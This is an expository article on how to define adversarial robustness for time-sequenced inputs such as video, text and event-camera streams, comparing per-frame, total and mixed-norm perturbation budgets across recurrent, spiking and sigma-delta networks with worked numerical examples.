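# Defining adversarial robustness for input sequences when the perturbation is spread over time

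## Robustness for one image, and what a sequence adds

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as the name of the digit in a picture. It is adversarially robust if no small, deliberately chosen change to the input can alter the label. Research on adversarial robustness began with single images, for which there is a standard definition. Many classifiers, however, receive their input over time, as video, text, or the signal of a sensor that reports only changes. The standard definition leaves several things unspecified for such inputs, and researchers have settled them in different ways.

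### The definition for a single image

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a perturbation too small to see could change a network's prediction. They named the altered images adversarial examples, and the term is still used in that sense. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of an altered panda picture that a network no longer labels "panda", although it looks identical to the original to a person.

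Robustness is the absence of such examples near a given image. Write x for the image, x[i] for the value of its i-th pixel, n for the number of pixels and f for the classifier. The standard condition is then:

f(x') = f(x) for every x' such that |x'[i] − x[i]| ≤ ε for all i = 1, ..., n

The number ε is the budget. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy justified the condition by the precision of the data. If ε is so small that the camera or file format would discard the difference, the classifier should not react to it. In practice researchers use larger budgets, commonly 8/255 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), which is eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image. The condition applies to one image at a time, so researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack.

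Limiting every pixel by the same ε amounts to limiting the maximum norm of the perturbation, that is, its largest single entry. Other norms measure size differently. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula

‖v‖_p = (|v[1]|^p + ... + |v[n]|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the sum norm, which adds up the absolute changes. With p = 2, it is the Euclidean norm, or straight-line distance, and as p grows without limit, it approaches the maximum norm. For some attacks, the size of the perturbation is instead the number of altered pixels, however much each one changes. Brightening every pixel of a 28 × 28 image (784 pixels) by 0.1 gives a maximum norm of 0.1, a Euclidean norm of 2.8 and a sum norm of 78.4. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a value of 1 in all three norms. A maximum-norm budget of 0.1 therefore allows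 the overall brightening but forbids the single white pixel, while a sum-norm budget of 1 does the opposite.

Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best because none matches human perception perfectly. The field has not settled on one either. The experiments in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) include one classifier trained against the sum norm, others trained against the maximum norm, and one trained against all three norms at once.

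The norm is only one way to describe what an attacker may do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines robustness more generally, by how badly the network does on the worst perturbation in an allowed set. This definition also applies to sequences, provided one specifies what the set contains.

Checking every member of the set is out of the question, so attackers search it with gradients. The gradient of the network's error with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the error fastest. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

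x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here L is the error measure and ∇L is its gradient. The attack works because many tiny changes add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have average size m, the attack shifts the sum by ε · m · n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an attack with a budget of 0.25 produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple classifier and 89.4% in a deeper one. The iterated attack, known as projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and moves the result back inside the budget after each one. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard tool for testing and training.

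A successful attack proves that a network is not robust at that input, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it is, because a better attack may exist. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image they tried against a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Even with an agreed definition, robustness remains hard to achieve and lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 defended models on the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 labels 75.28% of the test images correctly under attack and 93.6% without an attack, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5% without an attack.

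### Frames and events

A sequence x = (x_1, ..., x_T) consists of T frames. Each frame is the input at one time step and holds n values, where x_t[i] is value i of frame t. The perturbation d = (d_1, ..., d_T) has the same shape, and the network's input is x + d.

Video already comes in frames, but experimenters often make a sequence from a single image. *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual methods. Direct encoding shows the network the same image T times. Rate encoding turns each pixel into a random series of pulses, which are more frequent for brighter pixels. Direct encoding already leaves it ambiguous what an attacker can change. An attacker who alters the image before it is repeated must use the same perturbation at every step, d_1 = ... = d_T, and so chooses n numbers. An attacker who can alter each copy separately chooses T · n. Under the same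 ε, the second attacker is at least as strong as the first.

Event cameras depart further from the single image. Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), in *Event-based Vision*, explain how they work. Each pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at the moment of its last event and keeps comparing it with the present value. When the difference reaches a threshold C, the pixel emits an event, which consists of a place, a time and a sign:

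L(t_k) − L(t_{k−1}) = p_k · C

L is the logarithm of the brightness at that pixel, t_k is the time of its k-th event, and p_k is +1 if the pixel got brighter and −1 if it got darker. Typical sensors react to illumination changes of 10% to 50%. They produce many events during fast motion and hardly any when the scene is still. Time stamps are precise to about a microsecond, but they shift when too many events overload the shared output line. *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026) uses the same equation for current sensors.

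For most networks, software first sorts the raw event stream into T time bins. Each bin becomes a frame that records, for each pixel, either the number of events or only whether there were any (1 or 0). A budget of 8/255 is meaningless for a value that can only be 0 or 1. An attacker can instead add an event, delete one, or move one to another bin, and the single-image definition has no counterpart to moving an event between bins.

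### Three kinds of network

A recurrent network carries an internal state from step to step. In the simple version that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked, the state h_t is

h_t = tanh(W · h_{t−1} + U · x_t + b)

where W, U and b are learned weights and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Because h_{t−1} enters the formula, a change to one frame can affect every later state.

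Spiking networks also have a state, though their units exchange only pulses. The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In the notation of Ding, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks*, slightly simplified, its update is

v_t = λ · u_{t−1} + w · s_t

The vector s_t holds the incoming pulses, w holds the weights, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous potential u_{t−1} carries over. If v_t reaches the threshold, the unit emits a pulse and resets u_t to zero; otherwise u_t = v_t. If the threshold is 1, λ is 0.9 and the weighted input is 0.3 at every step, the potential rises from 0.3 to 0.57, 0.81 and then 1.03, so the unit fires at step four. With an input of 0.4, it fires at step three. The perturbation accumulates in the potential until the unit fires, so a small, steady change in the input moves the pulse one step earlier.

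*Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) treats spiking networks as a special case of recurrent networks, because a spiking network's state at each step depends on its previous state, even without recurrent connections. Much of what holds for recurrent networks therefore also applies to spiking networks.

Sigma-delta networks look similar at first and behave quite differently. O'Connor and Welling (2016), in *Sigma-Delta Quantized Networks*, designed them to save computation on video, where successive frames are nearly alike. A unit sends only the change in its rounded value since the last step, and the receiver adds the changes up:

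S_t = S_{t−1} + W · (r(x_t) − r(x_{t−1}))

Here r rounds to whole numbers, and S_0 and r(x_0) are zero. Das (2025) works through a small example in *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks*, a dissertation on proving such networks robust. A unit with weights 2, 5 and −3 receives the rounded frames (1, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0). The first frame contributes 2 and the change between the frames, (2, 1, 0), contributes 9, for a sum of 11. Applying the weights directly to the second frame gives the same result, 2 · 3 + 5 · 1 = 11.

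The agreement holds because all the earlier terms cancel, leaving S_t equal to W · r(x_t). O'Connor and Welling prove that the output of the whole network depends only on the current frame. In this idealised form, a sigma-delta network has a state but no effective memory, so a perturbation of one frame stops affecting the output as soon as a clean frame follows. Hardware versions can differ. The units in *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025), which run on an Intel research chip, send a change only when it exceeds a set threshold. A receiver may therefore hold a slightly outdated value that depends on earlier frames.

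A gradient attack on any of these networks starts by unrolling it, which means making a copy of the network for each time step and connecting each copy's state to the next. The unrolled network is an ordinary deep network without loops that takes all T frames as input. Applying the chain rule backwards through it gives a gradient for every value of every frame, including the effect of an early frame on a late output. The one-step and iterated attacks can then use these gradients as before.

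Gradient attacks on spiking networks need an additional technique because the firing rule is a step function. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so the chain rule gives no useful gradient. Researchers substitute a smooth curve for the step when they compute gradients and leave the network unchanged. Neftci and colleagues call the slope of this curve a surrogate gradient. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogates on the same spiking networks and found a large gap in attack success between the best and the worst. A spiking network may therefore withstand a gradient attack only because the attack used a poorly chosen surrogate.

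### The step to sequences

In 2016, published attacks on neural networks dealt mostly with image classifiers. Papernot and colleagues took the existing formulation, finding the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and applied it to recurrent networks. When the output is also a sequence, there is no class to change, so they looked for the smallest perturbation that brings the output within a chosen tolerance of the attacker's target sequence. They did not fix a norm for measuring the perturbation but suggested, as one example, the number of altered time steps, which is an early form of what later work calls a frame-count bound.

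Their main target was a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, reading one word per time step. The network stored each of 10,000 dictionary words as a list of 128 numbers. An attacker cannot change a word by ε, because almost no point near a word is itself a word. Papernot and colleagues therefore used the gradient only to find which direction would push the network towards the wrong answer. They picked a word in the review, replaced it with the dictionary word that lay most nearly in that direction, and repeated this until the classification flipped. They changed an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, and flipped the classification of all 2,000 training reviews.

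The result is a weak measurement of robustness, although it showed that unrolling works as a basis for attacks. The attacked reviews were the ones used to train the network, which classified all of them correctly. On 500 new reviews, its accuracy was 78.21% before any attack. The procedure also didn't look for the fewest possible replacements, so 9.18 is an upper limit on the number needed. Only one word in ten was replaced, but the changes were easy to see. In "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", the attack replaced "I" with "Excellent". Papernot and colleagues listed grammar as a task for later work.

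They also attacked a small recurrent network that turned synthetic ten-step sequences into other ten-step sequences. In the one example they show, large changes to single values at input steps 4 and 6 altered the output at steps 5 and 8. They did not report a success rate.

### What a definition for sequences must settle

The condition for a single image extends to sequences in the following form, where D is the set of allowed perturbations and g is the rule that turns the network's T outputs into one answer:

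g(f(x + d)) = g(f(x)) for every d in D

Completing the definition requires four choices, one of which is the kind of change that D allows. An attacker might alter brightness, swap words, or add and delete events. Yu and colleagues allow only retiming, which can change an event's time step but not its pixel or size.

A definition for sequences must also specify how the perturbation may be spread over time. A limit of ε on each value in every frame lets the attacker disturb all T frames at once. A single limit on the perturbation summed over all frames makes the attacker trade larger changes in some frames for smaller changes in others. A limit on the number of altered frames leaves most of the sequence clean. For T = 1, the first two limits coincide if both use the same norm, which is why researchers studying single images never had to choose between them.

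Papernot and colleagues assumed that the attacker has full access to the network's weights, as most work on images does. For a sequence, one must also say whether the attacker knows future frames. Deka and colleagues, in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), compute each d_t as its frame arrives, whereas the ordinary one-step attack needs the complete sequence before it can start.

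Finally, a definition must specify which output counts as wrong. The spiking classifier in *Towards Memory- and Time-Efficient Backpropagation for Training Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) averages its outputs over all T steps and takes the label from the average. Das takes the label at each step and uses the majority. Suppose there are two classes, and under attack the scores in favour of the correct one over five steps are 3, −1, −1, −1 and 1. The average is positive, so the first method gives the correct label, but the majority vote gives the wrong one by three to two.

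## Why checking each frame separately is not enough

The simplest way to extend the single-image definition to a sequence is to apply it to each frame separately. An analyst changes frame 1 within the budget while all other frames stay clean, then does the same with frame 2, and so on. If none of these changes alters the answer, the network has per-frame robustness for that sequence. Whole-sequence robustness is stricter because the answer must also stay the same when many frames change at once.

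Per-frame tests can still show where a sequence is sensitive. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) presented an early method for certifying recurrent networks, that is, for proving that no perturbation within a given budget changes the answer. The paper argued that the least noticeable attack on text may be the one that changes the fewest words, so it matters how hard it is to mislead a network through a single word. One experiment used handwritten digits stored as pen movements and certified each frame with the others fixed. For a "4", the safe budgets were comparatively small near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second. These per-frame budgets don't show how much the sequence can withstand when several frames change together.

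### Small changes that add up

A network can pass every single-frame test and still fail when the attacker may change many frames. This happens when three conditions hold. First, the network's state carries the effect of an early change forward to later steps. Second, the effects of changes in different frames point in the same direction and add up. Third, the margin of the decision is larger than the effect of any one change but smaller than their sum.

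A network with a single state value is enough to show this:

h_t = 0.9 · h_{t−1} + x_t, with h_0 = 0 and T = 20

The classifier reads its answer from the last state, h_20. A perturbation d_t of frame t loses a tenth of its effect at every later step, so the last state moves by

d_20 + 0.9 · d_19 + 0.9² · d_18 + ... + 0.9^19 · d_1

If the attacker may change one frame by at most ε, the last state moves by at most ε, and only a change to frame 20 has the full effect. The same change to frame 1 moves it by 0.135 ε. If the attacker may change every frame by ε, the effects form a geometric series:

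ε · (1 − 0.9^20) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 8.78 ε

A decision with a margin of 5 ε therefore passes all twenty single-frame tests but fails the sequence test. Suppose every clean frame has the value 1, which gives a last state of 8.78, and the classifier answers "yes" above 8.28. If ε is 0.1, lowering any one frame to 0.9 leaves the last state at 8.68 or higher, so the answer is still "yes". Lowering all twenty to 0.9 reduces the last state to 7.91, and the answer becomes "no".

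The two tests differ more when the state retains more of its value at each step. If it keeps half, changing all frames has about twice the effect of changing the last one. Over 20 steps, the factor is 18.2 if the state keeps 99% and 20 if it keeps everything. If it keeps nothing, the factor is 1, and the sequence test is no stricter than a test of the last frame. In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that robustness to changes in all frames implies robustness to changes in any one frame, but not the reverse.

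The example has only one state value, so all contributions automatically push along the same line. In a larger network, the effects of different frames could in principle cancel. An attacker who chooses the signs can prevent that, at least as long as the network responds roughly linearly. The formulas of Ko and colleagues reflect this. They enclose the network's curved functions between straight lines or planes, which gives an upper limit on each class score. That limit contains a sum over the frames,

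ε · ‖a_1‖ + ε · ‖a_2‖ + ... + ε · ‖a_T‖

where a_t holds the weights that link frame t to the limit. No term is negative, so each additional frame under attack can only raise the sum. The limit may overstate what an attacker can achieve, because a real tanh unit flattens out for large inputs and then passes on less of a further change.

Certificates are a poor measure of how much harm accumulates in the network itself. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, cut each 784-pixel MNIST digit into slices and fed them one by one to an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its state keeps. They first certified each slice separately, to match earlier work, and then all slices together, which they considered "more natural". With a budget of 0.01 for every pixel, they certified 91% of test images for a network that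 read four slices and 63% for one that read seven.

The attacker can produce exactly the same altered images with four slices as with seven, because both contain the same 784 pixels with the same budget per pixel. The drop therefore doesn't show that longer sequences let an attacker do more. Ryou and colleagues attribute it mainly to the method, whose approximation errors build up from frame to frame. They give the same reason for the smaller budgets they could certify for early slices. In the pen-movement data, early points also had smaller safe budgets than late ones, but another possible explanation there is that each frame stores the displacement from the previous point, so changing an early frame shifts the rest of the drawing.

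### Accumulation and reset in spiking networks

A spiking unit resembles the example above until it fires. Ding and colleagues follow the same unit through a clean run and a perturbed run and track the difference between the two membrane potentials. Write e_t for this difference, w for the unit's weights and Δs_t for the difference between the incoming pulses. Subtracting one run from the other gives

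e_t = λ · e_{t−1} + w · Δs_t

This equation is exact up to the unit's first pulse. Afterwards a further term enters, because a pulse resets the potential to zero:

e_t = λ · e_{t−1} + w · Δs_t − λ · (o_{t−1} · v_{t−1} − õ_{t−1} · ṽ_{t−1})

Here v is the potential before the reset, o is 1 if the unit fires and 0 otherwise, and the tilde marks the second run. Ding and colleagues drop the reset term and call what remains the membrane potential perturbation dynamics. If the perturbation of the input has a constant size J, as it does in the first layer when the network sees the same image at every step, the simplified equation has the solution

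e_t = J · (1 − λ^t) / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.9 and t = 20, the factor is again 8.78. Ding and colleagues also prove that the simplified dynamics are stable, meaning that the total size of the output is at most a fixed multiple of the total size of the input. Perturbations can still accumulate under this kind of stability, and with λ = 0.9 a constant perturbation can grow almost tenfold.

Dropping the reset makes the curve smooth, but it also removes the mechanism that could limit the perturbation. Over twelve steps, the unit from the previous section fires at steps 4, 8 and 12 with a clean input of 0.3, and at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12 with a perturbed input of 0.4. The perturbed potential is 0.27 above the clean one at step 3. At step 4 it is 0.63 below, because only the perturbed run has just had a reset. At step 12 the unit fires in both runs, which returns both potentials to zero and removes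 the difference. The simplified equation, which has no reset, gives a difference of 0.72 at that step.

So a reset can erase a perturbation from the potential, although it can also temporarily enlarge the difference. But by step 12 the perturbed unit has sent four pulses instead of three, and the extra pulse perturbs the next layer's input. Whether the harm accumulates depends on the later layers and on how the network forms its answer.

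Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingNav*, derive a condition under which no pulse changes at all. Their system steers a simulated robot through indoor scenes by camera, and a layer of spiking units serves as its memory. The potentials of this layer before reset are

v_t = M · u_{t−1} + W · r_t, with M = λ · I + H

The vector r_t holds the features of the current image, u_{t−1} holds the potentials after the last reset, I is the identity matrix, and W and H are learned weights. Let q_t be the perturbation of W · r_t. If the clean and perturbed runs start from the same state, the difference in any unit's potential at step t is at most

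B_t = ‖q_t‖ + ‖M‖ · ‖q_{t−1}‖ + ... + ‖M‖^{t−1} · ‖q_1‖

as long as no pulse has changed before step t. For a vector, the bars denote the largest absolute entry. For the matrix, they denote the largest row sum of absolute values. B_t is an accumulated budget: it adds up the perturbations of all frames so far and discounts older ones if ‖M‖ is below 1. The full version has one more term for a difference that already exists at the start.

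The second quantity in the condition is the spike margin m_t, the distance between the threshold and the clean potential closest to it. If B_t is smaller than m_t at every step, no unit can cross the threshold in one run and stay below it in the other, so both runs produce the same pulses. The scores the system uses to choose its action then change by at most B_t times the norm of the output weights. The condition has to hold at every step because a single changed pulse would reset a unit in only one run, and the formula for B_t would no longer apply.

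For one unit with λ = 0.9, no learned feedback and a perturbation of ε at every step, B_20 is 8.78 ε, as in the example. The condition may be hard to meet in a trained network. The margin is that of the unit closest to its threshold, and in a large layer some unit is likely to be close at any given step. The learned weights H can also raise ‖M‖ above 1, in which case older perturbations count for more than recent ones. If ‖M‖ is 1.1, the factor for 20 steps is 57. Failing the condition doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the bound assumes that all perturbations align in the worst possible way.

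### Timing, votes and networks without memory

A single-frame test misses retiming as well as accumulation in the state. Moving an event to the next time bin subtracts 1 from one frame and adds 1 to another, so it always involves two frames. Allowing changes to all frames doesn't solve the problem if the limit still applies to the values in each frame. When frames may contain only zeros and ones, a per-frame limit ε below 1 allows no change, while a limit of 1 lets the attacker replace every frame, so no value of ε allows only retiming. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) makes the related point that earlier robustness results for image classification do not by themselves establish that a speech classifier withstands timing changes that leave the number of events the same.

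The answer may also depend on the whole output sequence, in which case even a network without memory can fail. In the idealised sigma-delta networks that Das verifies, for example, a perturbed frame has no effect on the outputs at other steps, although outputs can vary with the step number because the network adds its constant terms again at each step.

The final label, however, is the majority vote over all frames. Suppose there are two classes and five frames, the network labels every clean frame correctly, and an attacker can flip the label of any frame by changing that frame. Changing one frame leaves a correct majority of four to one, so every single-frame test passes. But an attacker who changes three frames makes the wrong label win by three to two, because the effects of the perturbations add up in the vote, which happens outside the network.

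Das argues that sequences need a separate definition because the input changes over time and the network has an internal state. In this idealised network, the state carries no perturbation forward, so it does not justify a separate definition, but the vote does. Even so, searching over whole sequences adds little here. If each frame has its own limit, it is enough to test the frames one at a time and record whether each frame's label can flip, rather than whether the final answer does. An attacker who can flip only two of the five labels cannot overturn the vote. In a network with memory, testing frames one at a time is not enough, because the label at one step can depend on changes to several earlier frames.

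### Evidence from agents that act

Two recent studies compare single frames with sequences, or one attack schedule with another, in systems that act on what their cameras record. In these systems, a wrong action changes what the camera records next, so the effect of a perturbation can persist through the surroundings as well as through the network's state.

The SpikingNav experiments used camera faults such as motion blur, poor light and a cracked lens rather than deliberately chosen perturbations. The spiking image encoder was less robust than a conventional one at classifying single images. Its accuracy fell from 69.89% to 31.32% under image faults, while the conventional encoder's fell from 69.76% to 34.41%. But the complete spiking system was more robust than the conventional system when the task was to find a given type of object in a room. Its success rate fell from 34.12% in clean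 runs to 13.71% in runs with camera faults, while the conventional system's fell from 31.05% to 8.45%. The spiking system therefore kept 40% of its clean success rate, compared with 27% for the conventional system.

This is direct evidence that robustness on single images can be a poor predictor of robustness on sequences. It is weaker evidence for Zhang and colleagues' main explanation, that the spiking memory is responsible. The image and navigation tests used different collections of faults. Replacing only the conventional system's memory and decision part with the spiking version raised success under faults from 8.45% to 10.20%, but replacing only the image encoder also raised it, to 9.58%, even though the spiking encoder was less robust on single images.

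In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of real attacks on four agents that control simulated robots from camera images. Each agent has a world model, a network that learns to predict how the agent's surroundings will change, and a recurrent state that summarises what the agent has observed. The attacker knows all the weights and may change each pixel of an attacked frame by at most ε. Two of the benchmark's five attacks disturb the choice of action, one lowers the agent's estimate of its future reward, one pushes the recurrent state away from its clean value, and one makes that state inconsistent with the model's own prediction. Random noise serves as a comparison.

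The researchers ran the timing experiments on four movement tasks. They attacked all frames, only the first or second half of each run, or every second, fourth or sixth frame. They averaged 20 runs per setting and combined the results for budgets of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 into one score, where 1 means the maximum return at every budget. The table below gives the mean score over the five attacks for two of the agents.

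| Frames under attack | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every second | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Random noise on all frames left scores of 0.91 and 0.87, so the damage comes from the choice of perturbation rather than from poorer images. The damage also grows faster than the number of attacked frames. Attacks on every fourth frame lowered R2-Dreamer's score by only 0.02 more than random noise on the same frames. Attacks on every second frame lowered it by 0.18 more, about nine times as much for twice as many frames. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, the extra drop rose about fourfold, from 0.05 to 0.22. If each attacked frame lowered the score independently, the extra drop should only have doubled.

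Under the sparse attacks, the agents performed almost as well as under random noise when there were three clean frames between attacks, but not when there was only one. *ARB4WM* concludes that clean images correct the internal state if enough of them arrive between attacks. That would fit a memory in which a perturbation fades unless the attacker keeps renewing it.

Attacks on the first half of the run did more damage than attacks on the second half, even though both schedules attack the same number of frames. The leaky integrator shows the opposite order. Changing its first ten frames by ε moves the last state by 2.27 ε, while changing the last ten moves it by 6.51 ε. One reason for the difference is that an agent's score adds up rewards over the whole run, so an early error has more time to reduce later rewards, whereas the integrator's answer depends only on the last state.

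Zhang and colleagues take the greater harm of early attacks as a sign that perturbations persist in the agent's recurrent state, but the robot's physical situation could explain it equally well. If an early attack makes a simulated walking robot fall, it is still on the ground when the clean images return, and even an agent with an undisturbed state would have to get it up again. Falls could also explain the uneven effect of sparse attacks, since a few wrong actions may be harmless while slightly more cause a fall. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could stop the attack halfway, leave the robot where it is, and replace the agent's internal state with one computed from clean images of the same run. Any remaining harm would be due to the robot's situation.

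The agents may also be more vulnerable than these attacks show. The procedure optimises each frame's perturbation as the frame arrives, for its effect on the agent at that step. An attacker who planned perturbations for several frames together could accept a smaller immediate effect in return for a larger one later.

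## Limiting the size of the change: per step, in total, or both

When an attacker may change every frame, the result of a robustness test depends heavily on whether the budget limits the change to each frame, the total change across the sequence, or both. Researchers often write ε for any of these limits, although the same value of ε can allow very different attacks under each.

### The bounds and how they relate

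A per-step bound gives each frame its own budget:

‖d_t‖_p ≤ ε for every t = 1, ..., T

An attacker who leaves one frame clean cannot use the saved budget in another. A total bound treats the sequence as a single list of T · n values and limits the norm of that list:

‖d‖_p = (sum of |d_t[i]|^p over all t and i)^(1/p) ≤ B

Under the maximum norm, limiting the change per frame is the same as limiting it over the whole sequence, because the largest change in the sequence is also the largest change in some frame. The two limits differ under the Euclidean norm and the sum norm, where every altered frame adds to the total.

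A mixed norm measures each frame with an inner norm p and then combines the T results with an outer norm q:

‖d‖_{p,q} = (‖d_1‖_p^q + ... + ‖d_T‖_p^q)^(1/q)

A limit on the mixed norm is a per-step bound if the outer norm is the maximum norm, and a total bound if the inner and outer norms are the same. Taking the Euclidean norm within each frame and summing across frames gives a bound that differs from both.

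These measures constrain one another. Write a_t for the Euclidean norm of d_t. Then, for any perturbation,

max a_t ≤ √(a_1² + ... + a_T²) ≤ a_1 + ... + a_T ≤ √T · √(a_1² + ... + a_T²) ≤ T · max a_t

The first inequality holds because the largest a_t² is one of the terms under the root. The second follows from squaring both sides, since the square of the sum contains all the squares plus nonnegative products. The third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which becomes an equality when all frames change by the same amount. The last holds because no a_t exceeds the largest one. The same reasoning for the n values in a frame shows that a limit of ε per pixel allows a Euclidean norm of up to √n · ε.

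A sequence of 20 frames with 784 pixels each has 15,680 values. A limit of 0.1 per pixel allows a Euclidean norm of 2.8 in one frame, as in the single-image example, and 0.1 · √15,680 ≈ 12.5 over the whole sequence. A total Euclidean budget of 2.8 allows only about 0.022 per pixel if the attacker spreads it evenly over the whole sequence. The table compares three budgets that allow the same uniform change when the attacker alters a single frame.

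| Budget | Change per pixel, one frame altered | Change per pixel, all 20 altered evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel at most 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total Euclidean norm at most 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Sum of the frames' Euclidean norms at most 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Two networks tested "at ε = 0.1" may therefore have faced attacks of very different strength. If one test limited the change to each pixel and the other limited the total Euclidean norm, the first attacker could make a perturbation 125 times as large in the Euclidean norm. Converting the numbers only partly solves the problem. As with single images, each limit still allows some changes that the other forbids, so a network can pass either test and fail the other.

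In *VCR-Bench*, a benchmark with 30 video classifiers and 14 attacks, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) list perturbation budgets and frame sampling among the reasons published robustness figures are hard to compare. They use a limit of 8/255 per pixel for all attacks with full access to the weights. This makes results within the benchmark comparable, but they acknowledge that it covers only one operating point.

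### Longer sequences

Under a per-step bound, the largest allowed Euclidean norm grows in proportion to √T, and the largest allowed sum over frames grows in proportion to T. Under a total Euclidean bound, if the change is spread evenly, each frame's share shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Using 80 frames instead of 20 in the example above would therefore halve the change per pixel from 0.022 to 0.011.

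How much harm this does depends on the network's memory. In the one-value network from the previous section, the state keeps 90% of its value at each step, and an attacker tries to move the final state as far as possible. The table shows how far each budget lets the attacker move it. The last column is for a state that keeps all of its value.

| Budget | 90% kept, T = 20 | 90% kept, very large T | 100% kept |
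|---|---|---|---|
| Each change at most ε | 8.78 ε | 10 ε | T · ε |
| Total Euclidean norm at most B | 2.28 B | 2.29 B | √T · B |
| Sum of absolute changes at most B | B | B | B |

The attacker's best strategy also depends on the bound. Under the per-step bound, the attacker uses the full ε at every step. Under the Euclidean bound, the attacker makes each change proportional to its remaining effect on the last state, so later frames change more. Under the sum bound, the attacker puts the entire change into the last frame, where a unit of change has the largest effect.

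The appropriate bound depends on the attacker. A per-step bound suits an attacker who controls the camera signal throughout and wants every frame to look normal, while a total bound suits one with a limited resource, such as the energy needed to interfere with a machine. A total bound can be misleading when the sequence is one image shown T times. An attacker who alters the image once, before the network repeats it, makes the same perturbation whether T is 5 or 20, but its Euclidean norm over the whole sequence is twice as large for T = 20. A test with a fixed total budget would therefore let the attacker alter the image less when the network reads it more times.

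### Mixed norms and sparse attacks on video

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, wanted to fool a video classifier by changing as few frames as possible. They measured the perturbation with a Euclidean norm within each frame and a sum across frames. Instead of fixing a budget, they put a price λ on size and minimised

λ · (‖d_1‖_2 + ... + ‖d_T‖_2) − (classification error)

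The outer sum penalizes spreading a change over many frames. A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 1 in a single frame has a penalty of 1. If the attacker spreads the same total Euclidean norm evenly over 20 frames, each frame has a norm of 0.224 and the penalty rises to 4.47. The penalty also grows as fast for the first small change to a clean frame as for later ones, so a frame stays clean unless changing it raises the error enough to outweigh the penalty. With a single Euclidean norm over the whole sequence, the first small change to a clean frame adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the attack usually changes every frame a little. The inner Euclidean norm does not similarly concentrate the change in a few pixels within a frame.

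Wei and colleagues attacked networks in which a convolutional part processed each frame and a recurrent part combined the frames. The videos came from UCF101, a dataset with 101 classes of human action. In one experiment, they allowed perturbations only in the first few frames.

| Frames changed, of 40 | Videos misclassified | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
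| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The mean change rose almost 28-fold as the number of frames fell from 40 to 1. The experiment therefore shows that changes to a few frames can suffice if they are large enough, but it provides little evidence about how concentrated and spread-out attacks compare at an equal budget.

The recurrent part of the network carried the perturbation into clean frames. In four example videos with changes only in the first eight frames, the network also gave wrong labels for later, clean frames, although in one video the last four labels were correct again. Wei and colleagues then changed the first 20 of 40 frames and compared kinds of memory. The attack succeeded on 95.2% of videos against a simple recurrent network, 100% against each of two networks with gated memory, and 87.3% against a network with no memory that only averaged the features of all frames.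 Wei and colleagues concluded that long memory helps a perturbation spread. But most of the attack's success evidently did not need memory, since altering half the frames usually changed the average enough to produce a wrong label.

In the same set-up, attacks using an ordinary Euclidean norm fooled the network more often than those using the mixed norm. The mixed norm left some of the 20 available frames almost unchanged, so less of the perturbation reached the clean frames. Concentrating the perturbation in fewer frames thus constrains the attacker, even if it may make the attack harder to notice or require less computation.

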